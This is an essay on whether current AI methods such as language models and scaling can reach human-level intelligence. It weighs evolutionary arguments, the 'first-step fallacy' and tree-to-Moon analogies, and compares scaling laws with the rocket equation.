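Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, and people could have existed on a planet where nothing flew, so the repetition is good evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, and we couldn't have asked how hard it is to evolve if it hadn't, so its evolution is weaker evidence.

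Lesser forms of intelligence evolved repeatedly outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like these from the first nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

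They point out several gaps in this evidence. All these animals inherited neurons, which they treat as having evolved only once, so evolving them may have taken extraordinary luck. The animals may also share less obvious advantages, just as eyes evolved in many lines but all use proteins called opsins that a common ancestor already had. A crow's brain might work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can't become a general thinker. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may be the reason, since we have driven the other hominids extinct and taken over the niche they might have filled.

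Karpathy told Patel that he would expect intelligence to evolve fairly rarely, but he counted ravens as slight evidence that it arose several times, because their brains differ so much from ours. Patel replied with an idea he credits to Carl Shulman and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Birds may have evolved a kind of brain that scales, but a bird with a much bigger one couldn't fly. Our ancestors had hands, so they benefited from learning to use tools, and they could partly digest food outside the body, which left more energy for the brain. If this is right, human intelligence is rare because few animals benefit from a larger brain. That would be good news for AI engineers, because the weight limit on birds' brains would not apply to data centers.

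### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution is another clue. Hanson asks us to imagine that someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and that we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years both open after 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, so we can't tell from the times how difficult the hard locks were. But the time left at the end is typically about as long as the gap between hard locks, so we can use it to estimate roughly how many there were.

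Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. A step in evolution is hard if, on average, it would take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. If intelligence required seven hard steps, then among similar planets where it evolved, about (4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷, or roughly a fifth, would have had it as early as Earth did. With a hundred hard steps, the share would be less than one in a billion, so intelligence probably required only a few.

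Shulman and Bostrom add that, on this model, at most one hard step probably occurred after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This supports the view that the last stretch to human intelligence was short, but a single hard step can be arbitrarily hard, like the million-year lock. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised the model, used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should roughly match the time a planet stays habitable, so he thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer and that we are an exception. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom think the self-sampling assumption gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support.

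Finding complex animals that evolved independently on another planet would do more to settle the second step than any argument about coin tosses. Engineers can also bypass that step. Each time they reproduce an ability that evolved only in people, they show that engineering can produce it, however unlikely it was to evolve. Language is the obvious example, but an awkward one, because language models learned it from people.

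### Squirrels and ghosts

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks learning from people is the wrong way for AI to start. He told Patel that animals have goals, try things and see what happens, and that no one shows an infant how to move its eyes or tongue. Language models train on examples of what people wrote. This is a form of supervised learning, which Sutton says does not happen in nature: "Squirrels don't go to school." He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

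Patel objected that no squirrel has made a semiconductor, and that Henrich's hunters learn by imitation. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Patel later suggested to Karpathy that the underlying algorithm might be simple, because evolution had reached the squirrel's level right after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. But the first squirrels appeared about half a billion years after that, so the timing doesn't support his suggestion.

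Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees that animals do almost no supervised learning, but he doubts that they prove a machine could learn everything from experience alone. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth because evolution has already given its brain a powerful start. It wouldn't get very far if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program does. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model by having it learn to predict large amounts of text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He considers the resulting model less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from human documents.

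The zebra is a good answer to the strongest form of Sutton's claim. A squirrel's abilities come from both evolution and a lifetime of experience, so they don't prove that learning from nothing is possible. But Patel found a weakness in the comparison between pretraining and evolution. Human DNA holds far too little information to specify the brain's synapses one by one, so evolution must pass on mostly a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, and that the facts may even get in the way. He wants researchers to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can still solve problems.

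By 2026 Sutton had started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and his position sounded milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he describes animal learning as a "source of inspiration but not constraint" and puts language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence, a larger share than the word "veneer" suggests. He also says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. His main complaint is that a language model's weights, the values set in training, stop changing once people use it. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance, including what a particular client likes.

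Updating the weights after each new example tends to erase what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes researchers can solve it by letting each weight change at its own rate and by regularly adding new random units to the network. Javed thinks developers would have to train new models from scratch with these methods, because existing models have not learned how to keep learning.

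Karpathy suggests that language models, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals as planes are to birds, permanently different but still able to change the world. He also considers the possibility that developers will gradually make them more like animals. Planes fly without flapping, so the comparison would hold if language models could do without the kind of learning that squirrels rely on. Models with fixed weights already complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, which supports Karpathy's suggestion for work of that length. It is much weaker evidence about jobs in which people need months to learn what makes them useful.

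Such a job would make a good test. A company could hire a new employee, give the same work to a model with fixed weights that can keep written notes, and compare the two after a year. If the model kept up, machines could do without this part of animal learning. If it fell behind, and models that update their weights did not, Sutton would be right that learning has to continue. He would still have to show that human text is a bad place to start. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which never saw a human game of Go but beat AlphaGo, which had learned from human games. But Go is a small, closed domain with fixed rules, and no program that began without human knowledge has overtaken language models at ordinary human work.

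## Ladders, trees and the Moon as arguments against current methods

Sutton thinks that developers of language models started in the wrong place. If he is right, the models could improve for years without bringing human-level AI much closer. For about sixty years, critics have compared this kind of progress to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. The climber gets closer, but even the tallest known tree, a California redwood about 116 meters high, covers only about one three-millionth of the distance.

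### From machine translation to the Moon

The reasoning goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who organized the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 and later lost faith in the project. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts what he called the fallacy of the first step, the assumption that once a computer can do something badly, a little more development will make it do it well. Bar-Hillel replied that getting a computer to do a task poorly usually takes less work than getting from there to doing it well.

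The tree analogy comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described early success followed by unexpected difficulty in one branch of AI after another. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the Moon. He saw two possible reasons for the slowdown. AI might be like acceleration toward the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last, or it might face a discontinuity, as the tree climber does. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he added that a discontinuity calls for "entirely different techniques" instead of greater effort.

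The book applies Bar-Hillel's phrase to STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems written in English. Bobrow called it a first step toward communicating with computers in ordinary language. But STUDENT always took "times" to mean multiplication, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as one quantity multiplied by another. When a sentence was ambiguous, it looked for a reading that gave equations it could solve. Ordinary conversation has no equations to settle which reading is right, so Bobrow could have improved STUDENT's algebra indefinitely without teaching it to converse.

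In a version by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, the climber is a monkey. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes it in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists the first-step fallacy as the first of four common mistakes about AI. She notes that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz-show program Watson and GPT-3 as steps toward more general AI. In slides for a talk, she also quotes Hubert Dreyfus's name for the unexpected obstacle, "the commonsense knowledge problem".

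In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2012) compared deep learning to a ladder. He granted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had built a better ladder, but warned that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the Moon. He wrote that deep learning had no good way to represent causes or make logical inferences, would struggle with abstract ideas, and was far from using knowledge such as what objects are for.

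The physicist David Deutsch made a harsher comparison the same year, in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He wrote that expecting to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) without understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. This is harsher because a monkey in a tree is at least slightly closer to the Moon, whereas a taller skyscraper is no closer to flying. By AGI he means a program that can create new explanations, as people do. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, gives his view as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." According to Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thinks AGI is possible but requires a major breakthrough in understanding how human thought works.

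### Rodney Brooks's airplanes and rockets

*An Analogy For The State Of AI* gives the fullest version, which Brooks calls a more sophisticated form of the ladder story. In his analogy, AI research from 1956 onward produced the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning then solved the problem of engine power and gave us airplanes. Human-level AI is on the Moon, so reaching it takes rockets, which rely on different principles and equations. Brooks writes that no improvement to the basic design of current AI over the next 100 years will get us there. He adds that we don't even know how strong the gravity is.

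Replacing the tree with an airplane makes the comparison fairer, because airplanes are very useful. They changed war, trade and travel, and their engines have improved so much that those of 1920 are as obsolete as the Wrights'. Brooks expects deep learning to have effects as large and to change as radically. He can therefore predict great improvement in AI while denying that current methods will produce human-level AI, so impressive new products don't refute him.

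Brooks is unusually frank about where the comparison came from: "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." The analogy illustrates his view very well, but it gives readers who don't already share that view no reason to believe that current methods can't reach human-level AI.

The history of rockets doesn't support Brooks's timetable either. He says that in surveys of experts he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person. Airplanes could never have reached the Moon, but Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926, 23 years after the Wrights' first flight, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after it.

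A reader who commented on Brooks's post doubted that a single gap separates current AI from human-level AI. Only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, but the reader expected researchers to find many useful fragments of minds on the way to human-level AI and to learn something from each. The reader suggested a comparison with chemistry instead. People once thought that only a vital force could produce the molecules of living things, but chemists gradually learned to make more and more of them. The reader admitted that useful fragments might also tempt people to keep building longer ladders.

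### What the argument needs

Without the Moon, the argument has three premises:

1. Some measure of AI's ability is improving.
2. Human-level AI lies beyond a break, a point past which more improvement of the same kind brings it no nearer.
3. Current methods cannot cross the break.

If the second and third are true, current methods will never produce human-level AI, however much they improve.

Critics accept the first premise but often add that the measure is poor. Mitchell points out that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension. By 2021, programs had beaten people on several of these tests, and programs could succeed on many of the tests through statistical shortcuts. Marcus makes a similar complaint about scaling laws, which track how well a model predicts words, not how much it understands. These are good reasons to distrust a particular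 score, but researchers can address them with better tests.

The second and third premises seem obvious for trees because we know how far away the Moon is and roughly how tall a tree can grow. Nobody has the corresponding figures for AI. The history of aviation suggests the opposite conclusion. The first flight at Kitty Hawk, in 1903, covered 120 feet, and sixteen years later John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic nonstop in an airplane that worked on the same principles.

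Bar-Hillel himself used an analogy with the same weakness. In 1967 Seymour Papert of MIT told a conference about a psychologist who advised new teachers to spend three months in a circus, because an animal trainer who fails can blame only himself. Papert was hinting that people who failed to program computers should do the same. Bar-Hillel replied the next day with a story about a teacher who tried to teach lions chess and then conversation, and who disappeared after a night in their cage. But we know enough about lions to be sure they can't learn chess, and nobody knew that much about computers in 1967.

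The first-step fallacy is a real mistake, since early success doesn't prove that a method will reach its goal, but it doesn't prove that the method will fail either. In his preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of "impenetrable barriers", when it might be a normal part of overcoming great difficulties. To tell the two apart, a critic has to name an obstacle and explain why more work of the same kind won't overcome it. Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), replied that the limits Dreyfus had found applied to certain simple models and not to computers in general.

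### Four obstacles and what became of them

Chess was an early test. Dreyfus argued that strong players first use a sense of the whole board to notice where something interesting is happening, then work through possible moves. Programs had to rely on working through moves. MacHack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, once considered 26,000 possibilities for a single move, while a person considers 100 or 200. Dreyfus, who had lost to MacHack, wrote in 1972 that the program seemed to have reached a point of saturation, as he would expect given the limits of digital computers.

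Bar-Hillel had planned to tell the 1967 conference that six or seven good opening moves don't show that a computer can play the rest of a chess game. When Papert announced that MacHack played like a talented person with at least two years' experience, Bar-Hillel publicly admitted his blunder. He later went to MIT and also played the program. MacHack played by the book until the tenth move, when Bar-Hillel deliberately chose one that no expert would recommend. The program calculated for a minute and a half and made a terrible mistake.

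Dreyfus had been right about MacHack. In 1997, however, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second. Its designers had special chips and a much better way of scoring positions, but the program still searched through possible moves, the method Dreyfus thought would fail at that level. He was right that people play chess differently, but a machine didn't have to play as they do. Improving the existing method, the equivalent of climbing higher up the tree, was enough to beat the champion.

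Common sense remained an obstacle for longer. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, set out to prove that computers could not translate well without human help. His example, which *Five Generations of MT* calls the best known in the history of the field, is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator needs to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to give a machine all such knowledge. Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

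For a long time events supported him. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation, and a 1966 government report found no immediate prospect of useful results. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, still blamed the failure of programs that manipulated symbols by rule on their lack of common sense. Today an ordinary language model can translate the story correctly and explain which kind of pen it means. The model learned the facts about boxes and pens from text, without anyone entering them by hand.

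Bar-Hillel came close to foreseeing this. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs let them learn. But his main report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticizing the "overestimation of statistics", and learning statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text is what eventually worked. Translation is therefore a good historical example of a break, since success came from a different method rather than from writing more rules. Bar-Hillel was right about the old method's limits but wrong to say "never".

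The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Dreyfus reported that a geometry program won praise for a supposedly new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but the proof dated from about AD 300. In 1972 he reported no further progress in purely mechanical mathematics.

This obstacle no longer stands, because the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture by Bernhard Riemann about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that one of the company's models, with no human input, found the core of a surprisingly fast algorithm for a famous logic problem. Many results in computer science had assumed that no such algorithm existed. Simon correctly predicted what computers would do, though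 he was wrong by decades about when. Marcus's doubts about logical inference may have been fair to the networks of 2012, but they did not predict well what later networks would do.

Driving is a more mixed case. Mitchell opens her paper with predictions that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020, none of which came true. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus graded his own 2022 article in 2024 and wrote that there was "still no commercial rollout". That was too harsh, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

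*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published in *Fortune* in November 2026, reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California had just barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Most human drivers would know to stay behind those patrol cars. Waymo has made such failures rare enough to run a large service, but it hasn't eliminated them, so the critics are still partly right about driving.

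In these few cases, critics tended to be right when they challenged a date and wrong when they said something would never happen. Famous cases may make critics look worse than they deserve, though, because an obstacle is more likely to get attention once someone overcomes it.

### Where the critics stand now

Marcus still thinks that language models won't become AGI. At a December 2025 event reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he called them a useful chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like. He said that they lack world models, meaning internal accounts of how the world works, and that they make things up even when told not to. He doesn't consider AGI impossible. In his 2024 report card, he wanted to soften the title of his earlier article to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

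That claim is both easier to defend and less informative than his 2012 list of obstacles, because "some directions" will stay true as long as AI does anything badly. The list named specific obstacles, such as logical inference, so it could turn out to be wrong.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more specific candidate in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A plausible cause is that a developer can have a model attempt millions of proofs or programs and reward the correct ones automatically, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Chess and mathematics have verifiable results, so AI's success at them is weak evidence about open-ended tasks. Its success at translation is harder to dismiss,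 because no automatic check can show that a translation is good.

Some evidence supports these arguments. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that newer models did no better than chance. With 92 pairs, luck alone typically moves a score by about five points, so the difference between 60% and chance is uncertain. But METR reported in November that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

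If METR is right, the chasm may be growing only because AI improves faster on one side than on the other, which would be a difference in speed rather than a break. Kapoor and his co-authors don't claim to have found a break. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

### How soon could a new method arrive?

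In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander argued that AGI could still be close even if the critics are right that language models can't become AGI. He lists the discoveries that led to current models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017 and longer reasoning in 2024. By his account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else, so neither would start from scratch.

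Nine years have passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning began. Alexander applies a rule of thumb that a wait will last about as long again as it already has, so he expects another advance as big as the transformer in nine years and one as big as deep learning in sixteen. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the remaining wait will be at most a third of the time already elapsed, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and about five for one as big as deep learning.

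He thinks the rule may be too cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will do more of the research. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and the big computers now exist. If language models stopped improving, he expects AI companies would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume from where it had stopped.

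One weakness of the rule is that, at best, it predicts a discovery as important as the transformer. That discovery may not supply what language models lack. If only half of such discoveries would, a 25% chance falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two independent discoveries, each with a 25% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting both is about 6%.

Alexander also made his list by working back from the models that succeeded. It leaves out the expert systems of the 1980s, which relied on rules from human specialists, and Japan's huge Fifth Generation project. A forecaster in 1985 might have counted both as advances, but Mitchell describes how they raised hopes of a new era in AI and then disappointed people.

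His account of what AI companies would do depends on their noticing the problem. He says himself that they have little reason to risk a new method while their current one still gives results. But if the break is in open-ended work and companies mostly track verifiable tasks, their scores could rise for years while AI got no closer to human level. Dreyfus's man in the tree has the same problem, since he keeps getting higher until he reaches the top.

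Alexander's 25% is therefore little more than a guess, but these objections don't undermine his main point that "current methods won't get there" doesn't imply "it is a long way off". Even Deutsch, who separates AI from AGI more sharply than anyone else here, wrote in 2012 that only one idea might be missing, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Brooks needs a separate argument for his prediction of a very long wait, and the airplane and rocket analogies don't provide one.

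### What would show a break

Both sides first have to agree on what counts as a current method. Otherwise, critics can credit every success to a new method, and optimists can blame every failure on too little computing power. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and outside tools to models that began by predicting text. Marcus counts some additions as support for his view, citing AlphaGeometry, which combines a neural network with a symbolic program. Alexander treats longer reasoning as part of the same family of methods.

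A fair test would keep the design fixed and increase only the compute and data. Testers would choose abilities that are weak now, such as judging research proposals or handling road closures unlike any in the training data. They would use human judges who didn't know which answers came from a machine.

If several generations of models kept improving at verifiable work but did not improve at these tasks, and a different design then did well with no more compute, that would be evidence of a break. Rule-based translation failed in roughly this way. Steady gains from scale alone would be evidence of continuity, as when chess programs got stronger for decades on faster computers.

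A flat score can mislead, however. Suppose a project takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of such projects, and a model with 99% accuracy per step finishes about 61%. Someone who recorded only finished projects would see years of failure and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy on individual steps had climbed steadily. They might conclude that researchers had found a fundamentally different method, like the rocket in the analogy.

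## Moon rockets and the lack of a theory of intelligence

Brooks compared reaching human-level AI to reaching the Moon to argue that current methods will never get there. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2024) makes the same comparison, but he argues that nobody can know whether current methods will succeed.

Evans contrasts AI with the Apollo program. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets. They knew how far away the Moon was, why their rockets didn't explode and what would happen if they made one 25% bigger. Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out from the Saturn rocket's specifications whether it would reach the Moon. AI developers don't know why large language models work, how big the models can get or how far they have to go. They keep building bigger ones, and Evans thinks the models seem to be getting close. His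 answer to whether they will get there is "Maybe, yes!"

Evans says AI researchers know neither how far they are from human-level AI nor how much closer each improvement brings them. A confident forecast requires knowing both, so the argument counts against Brooks as much as against anyone who is sure that human-level AI will arrive next year.

Apollo's engineers knew a little less than he suggests. They always knew how much thrust they needed, but no theory showed how to keep combustion stable in the F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V, and early versions destroyed themselves when it became unstable. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until combustion settled down again after the blast.

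### What the rocket equation provides

A rocket engine, as The Planetary Society's *Learn the rocket equation, part 1* (2017) explains, burns propellant and uses the energy to throw the products out of the back. Throwing out a small share of the rocket's current mass raises its speed by the same share of the exhaust speed. Burning off 1% of the mass therefore adds about 1% of the exhaust speed, however big the rocket is. Adding up these small gains until the propellant runs out gives the rocket equation:

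change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(fueled mass ÷ empty mass)

Turned around, it gives the rocket's mass ratio:

fueled mass ÷ empty mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Reaching orbit from Earth takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometers per second (km/s), including losses to air resistance and gravity during the climb. A good engine burning hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The ratio of the two speeds is 2.14, so the rocket's mass at launch must be e^2.14, or about 8.5, times its mass after the propellant is burned. Propellant therefore has to make up 88% of the launch mass.

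Brooks asks what would have happened if Earth had been bigger. For planets of equal density, surface gravity and the speed needed for orbit are both proportional to diameter. He suspects that today's chemical rockets couldn't reach orbit from a planet twice as wide as Earth, and that perhaps no chemical rocket ever could from one four times as wide. The equation shows why. The table also includes a smaller planet, which Brooks doesn't consider.

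| Diameter | Speed needed | Fueled ÷ empty mass | Propellant at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of Earth's | 4.7 km/s | 2.9 | 66% |
| Earth's | 9.4 km/s | 8.5 | 88% |
| twice Earth's | 18.8 km/s | 72 | 98.6% |
| four times Earth's | 37.6 km/s | 5,100 | 99.98% |

Doubling the speed a rocket must reach squares the mass ratio, and so does halving the exhaust speed. Shortt (2017) gives exhaust speeds of 3 to 4 km/s for typical chemical rockets. At 3 km/s, the ratio for Earth rises from 8.5 to 23.

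These figures are greatly simplified. They assume that losses to air and gravity grow in proportion to orbital speed, and they ignore the stronger engines that a heavier planet would require. They also leave out staging, which means dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up. If tanks and engines weigh 8% as much as the propellant, a single-stage rocket could not reach orbit from the planet twice as wide. It would have to burn 71 tons of propellant for every ton left at the end, but the tanks and engines for that much propellant would themselves weigh almost 6 tons. A rocket with two stages that each supplied half of the speed could reach orbit, with about 440 tons on the launch pad for each ton of cargo. On the planet four times as wide, a four-stage rocket would need nearly 200,000 tons per ton of cargo, which is an absurd size.

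The astronaut Don Pettit made a similar estimate, which Space.com reports in *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*. He assumed that a launch vehicle can be at most 96% propellant and that it must escape the planet, not just orbit it. On those assumptions, rockets could not leave a planet 50% wider than Earth.

So whether a technology can reach its goal may depend on a number that nobody has measured yet. Brooks points out that two hundred years ago, no one could have argued convincingly for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon. He takes the unknown depth of AI's gravity well as a reason to expect a very long wait, but he only imagines progressively bigger planets. For all anyone knows, human-level AI is as easy as leaving the planet in the first row of the table.

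### The nearest thing AI has to a rocket equation

AI's closest counterpart to the rocket equation is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's loss, or prediction error, and C is its training compute. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below L∞, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The rest of the loss is the reducible error. Researchers choose A and the exponent α to fit their measurements, and α determines how quickly the reducible error falls as compute increases.

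To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/α). If the exponent α is 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or about a million.

That exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI. By their formula, 25% more compute lowers the loss by about 1.1%, which answers a version of Evans's question about the bigger rocket.

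The philosopher Toby Ord examines how much compute such gains require in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. He notes that on OpenAI's own graph, loss fell from 6 to 3 while compute rose a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, whereas tractable problems in computer science rarely involve powers above 3. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and he remarks that in any other part of life we would expect to notice an improvement after spending 70 times as much.

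He doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. Early models were so cheap that a large company could afford to spend thousands of times as much, and a system that could replace half of all human labor would repay an enormous investment. Profits may also rise much faster than accuracy. A Moon rocket is a very inefficient way to move three people, but Apollo's engineers knew how much it would cost and the government could afford it.

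The millionfold figure needs correcting. Ord told 80,000 Hours that every halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no floor and so treats the entire loss as reducible. Subtracting a floor leaves a smaller quantity that shrinks proportionally faster, so the exponent is larger. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists exponents calculated with and without a floor, including one from Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue from theory for an exponent of one-sixth.

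| Source of the exponent | Floor subtracted? | Exponent | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | no | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, its own models | yes | 0.065 | 43,000 times |
| GPT-4, from a published graph | yes | 0.120 | 320 times |
| Chinchilla | yes | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Liu and Gore | yes | 1/6 | 64 times |

A floor also makes it impossible to halve some losses. The Chinchilla study estimated the floor at 1.69 for its data, so a model with a loss of 2 on that data could never get to 1. The studies used different text and methods, which explains some of the spread in the table. But nobody can observe the floor directly, and estimates of what further progress would require depend heavily on where researchers think it is.

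### Where the likeness to rockets fails

Engineers can use the rocket equation to calculate whether a rocket will be fast enough to reach orbit. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but loss is only indirect evidence of ability, and no known value of it corresponds to human-level AI.

Better algorithms also change the terms of the formula. Chemistry limits the exhaust speed of a hydrogen rocket to about 4.5 km/s, but no one has found a comparable limit for training methods. Ord argues that new algorithms have only lowered the constant in front and have not improved the poor scaling. Even so, if methods improve threefold a year, they supply Chinchilla's 90-fold increase in about four years without extra computers. This fits with Lu's conclusion in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) that, because returns diminish, progress can continue at an acceptable cost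 only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient.

New designs may improve the exponent too. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard network with one that grows during training. The growing network matched a standard one trained with 1.6 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at about 10²¹, the largest run. The fitted law implies 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is about 10,000 times the compute of the largest run. If the trend holds, Ord is wrong about this kind of improvement, though the gain is still small compared with the increases in the table.

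The other big difference is that the constants in a scaling law come from fitting a curve, whereas Newton's laws imply the rocket equation and engineers can measure an engine's exhaust speed on a test stand. Kaplan and colleagues write that some of their constants depend on how they split text into pieces and have no fundamental meaning. Their fit also suggested that developers should increase model size much faster than data. The Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained the early large models on too little text.

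Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how easily a scaling-law fit can go wrong. They trained networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

Marcus (2025) writes in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that scaling laws "aren't universal laws like gravity" and might not hold forever. He first wrote this in 2022, comparing them to Moore's law, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison in late 2024. They are right that scaling laws are observed regularities, and nobody knows where an unexplained regularity stops holding. But it doesn't follow that scaling laws are about to fail. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be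 a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws all began as regularities in measurements, before anyone could explain them.

Simon and colleagues say that researchers still don't know why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Two attempts at an answer from 2026 disagree. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two properties of text:

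- γ, how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text
- β, how quickly the correlation between two words weakens as the distance between them grows

In a small dataset, random noise hides the weak correlations between distant words, so a model can learn to use only a short stretch of context. More data reveals longer-range correlations. This leads to the prediction, with no constants left to fit, that reducible loss scales as the amount of data raised to the power −γ/(2β). The prediction matched small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

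Liu and Gore instead trace the exponents to general features of current networks, such as the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. They expect different data to change the coefficients but not the exponents. So training otherwise identical networks on texts with very different values of γ and β would help decide between the two theories. Either theory would make scaling laws more like the rocket equation, but neither predicts what a model with a given loss can do.

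### Steam engines before thermodynamics

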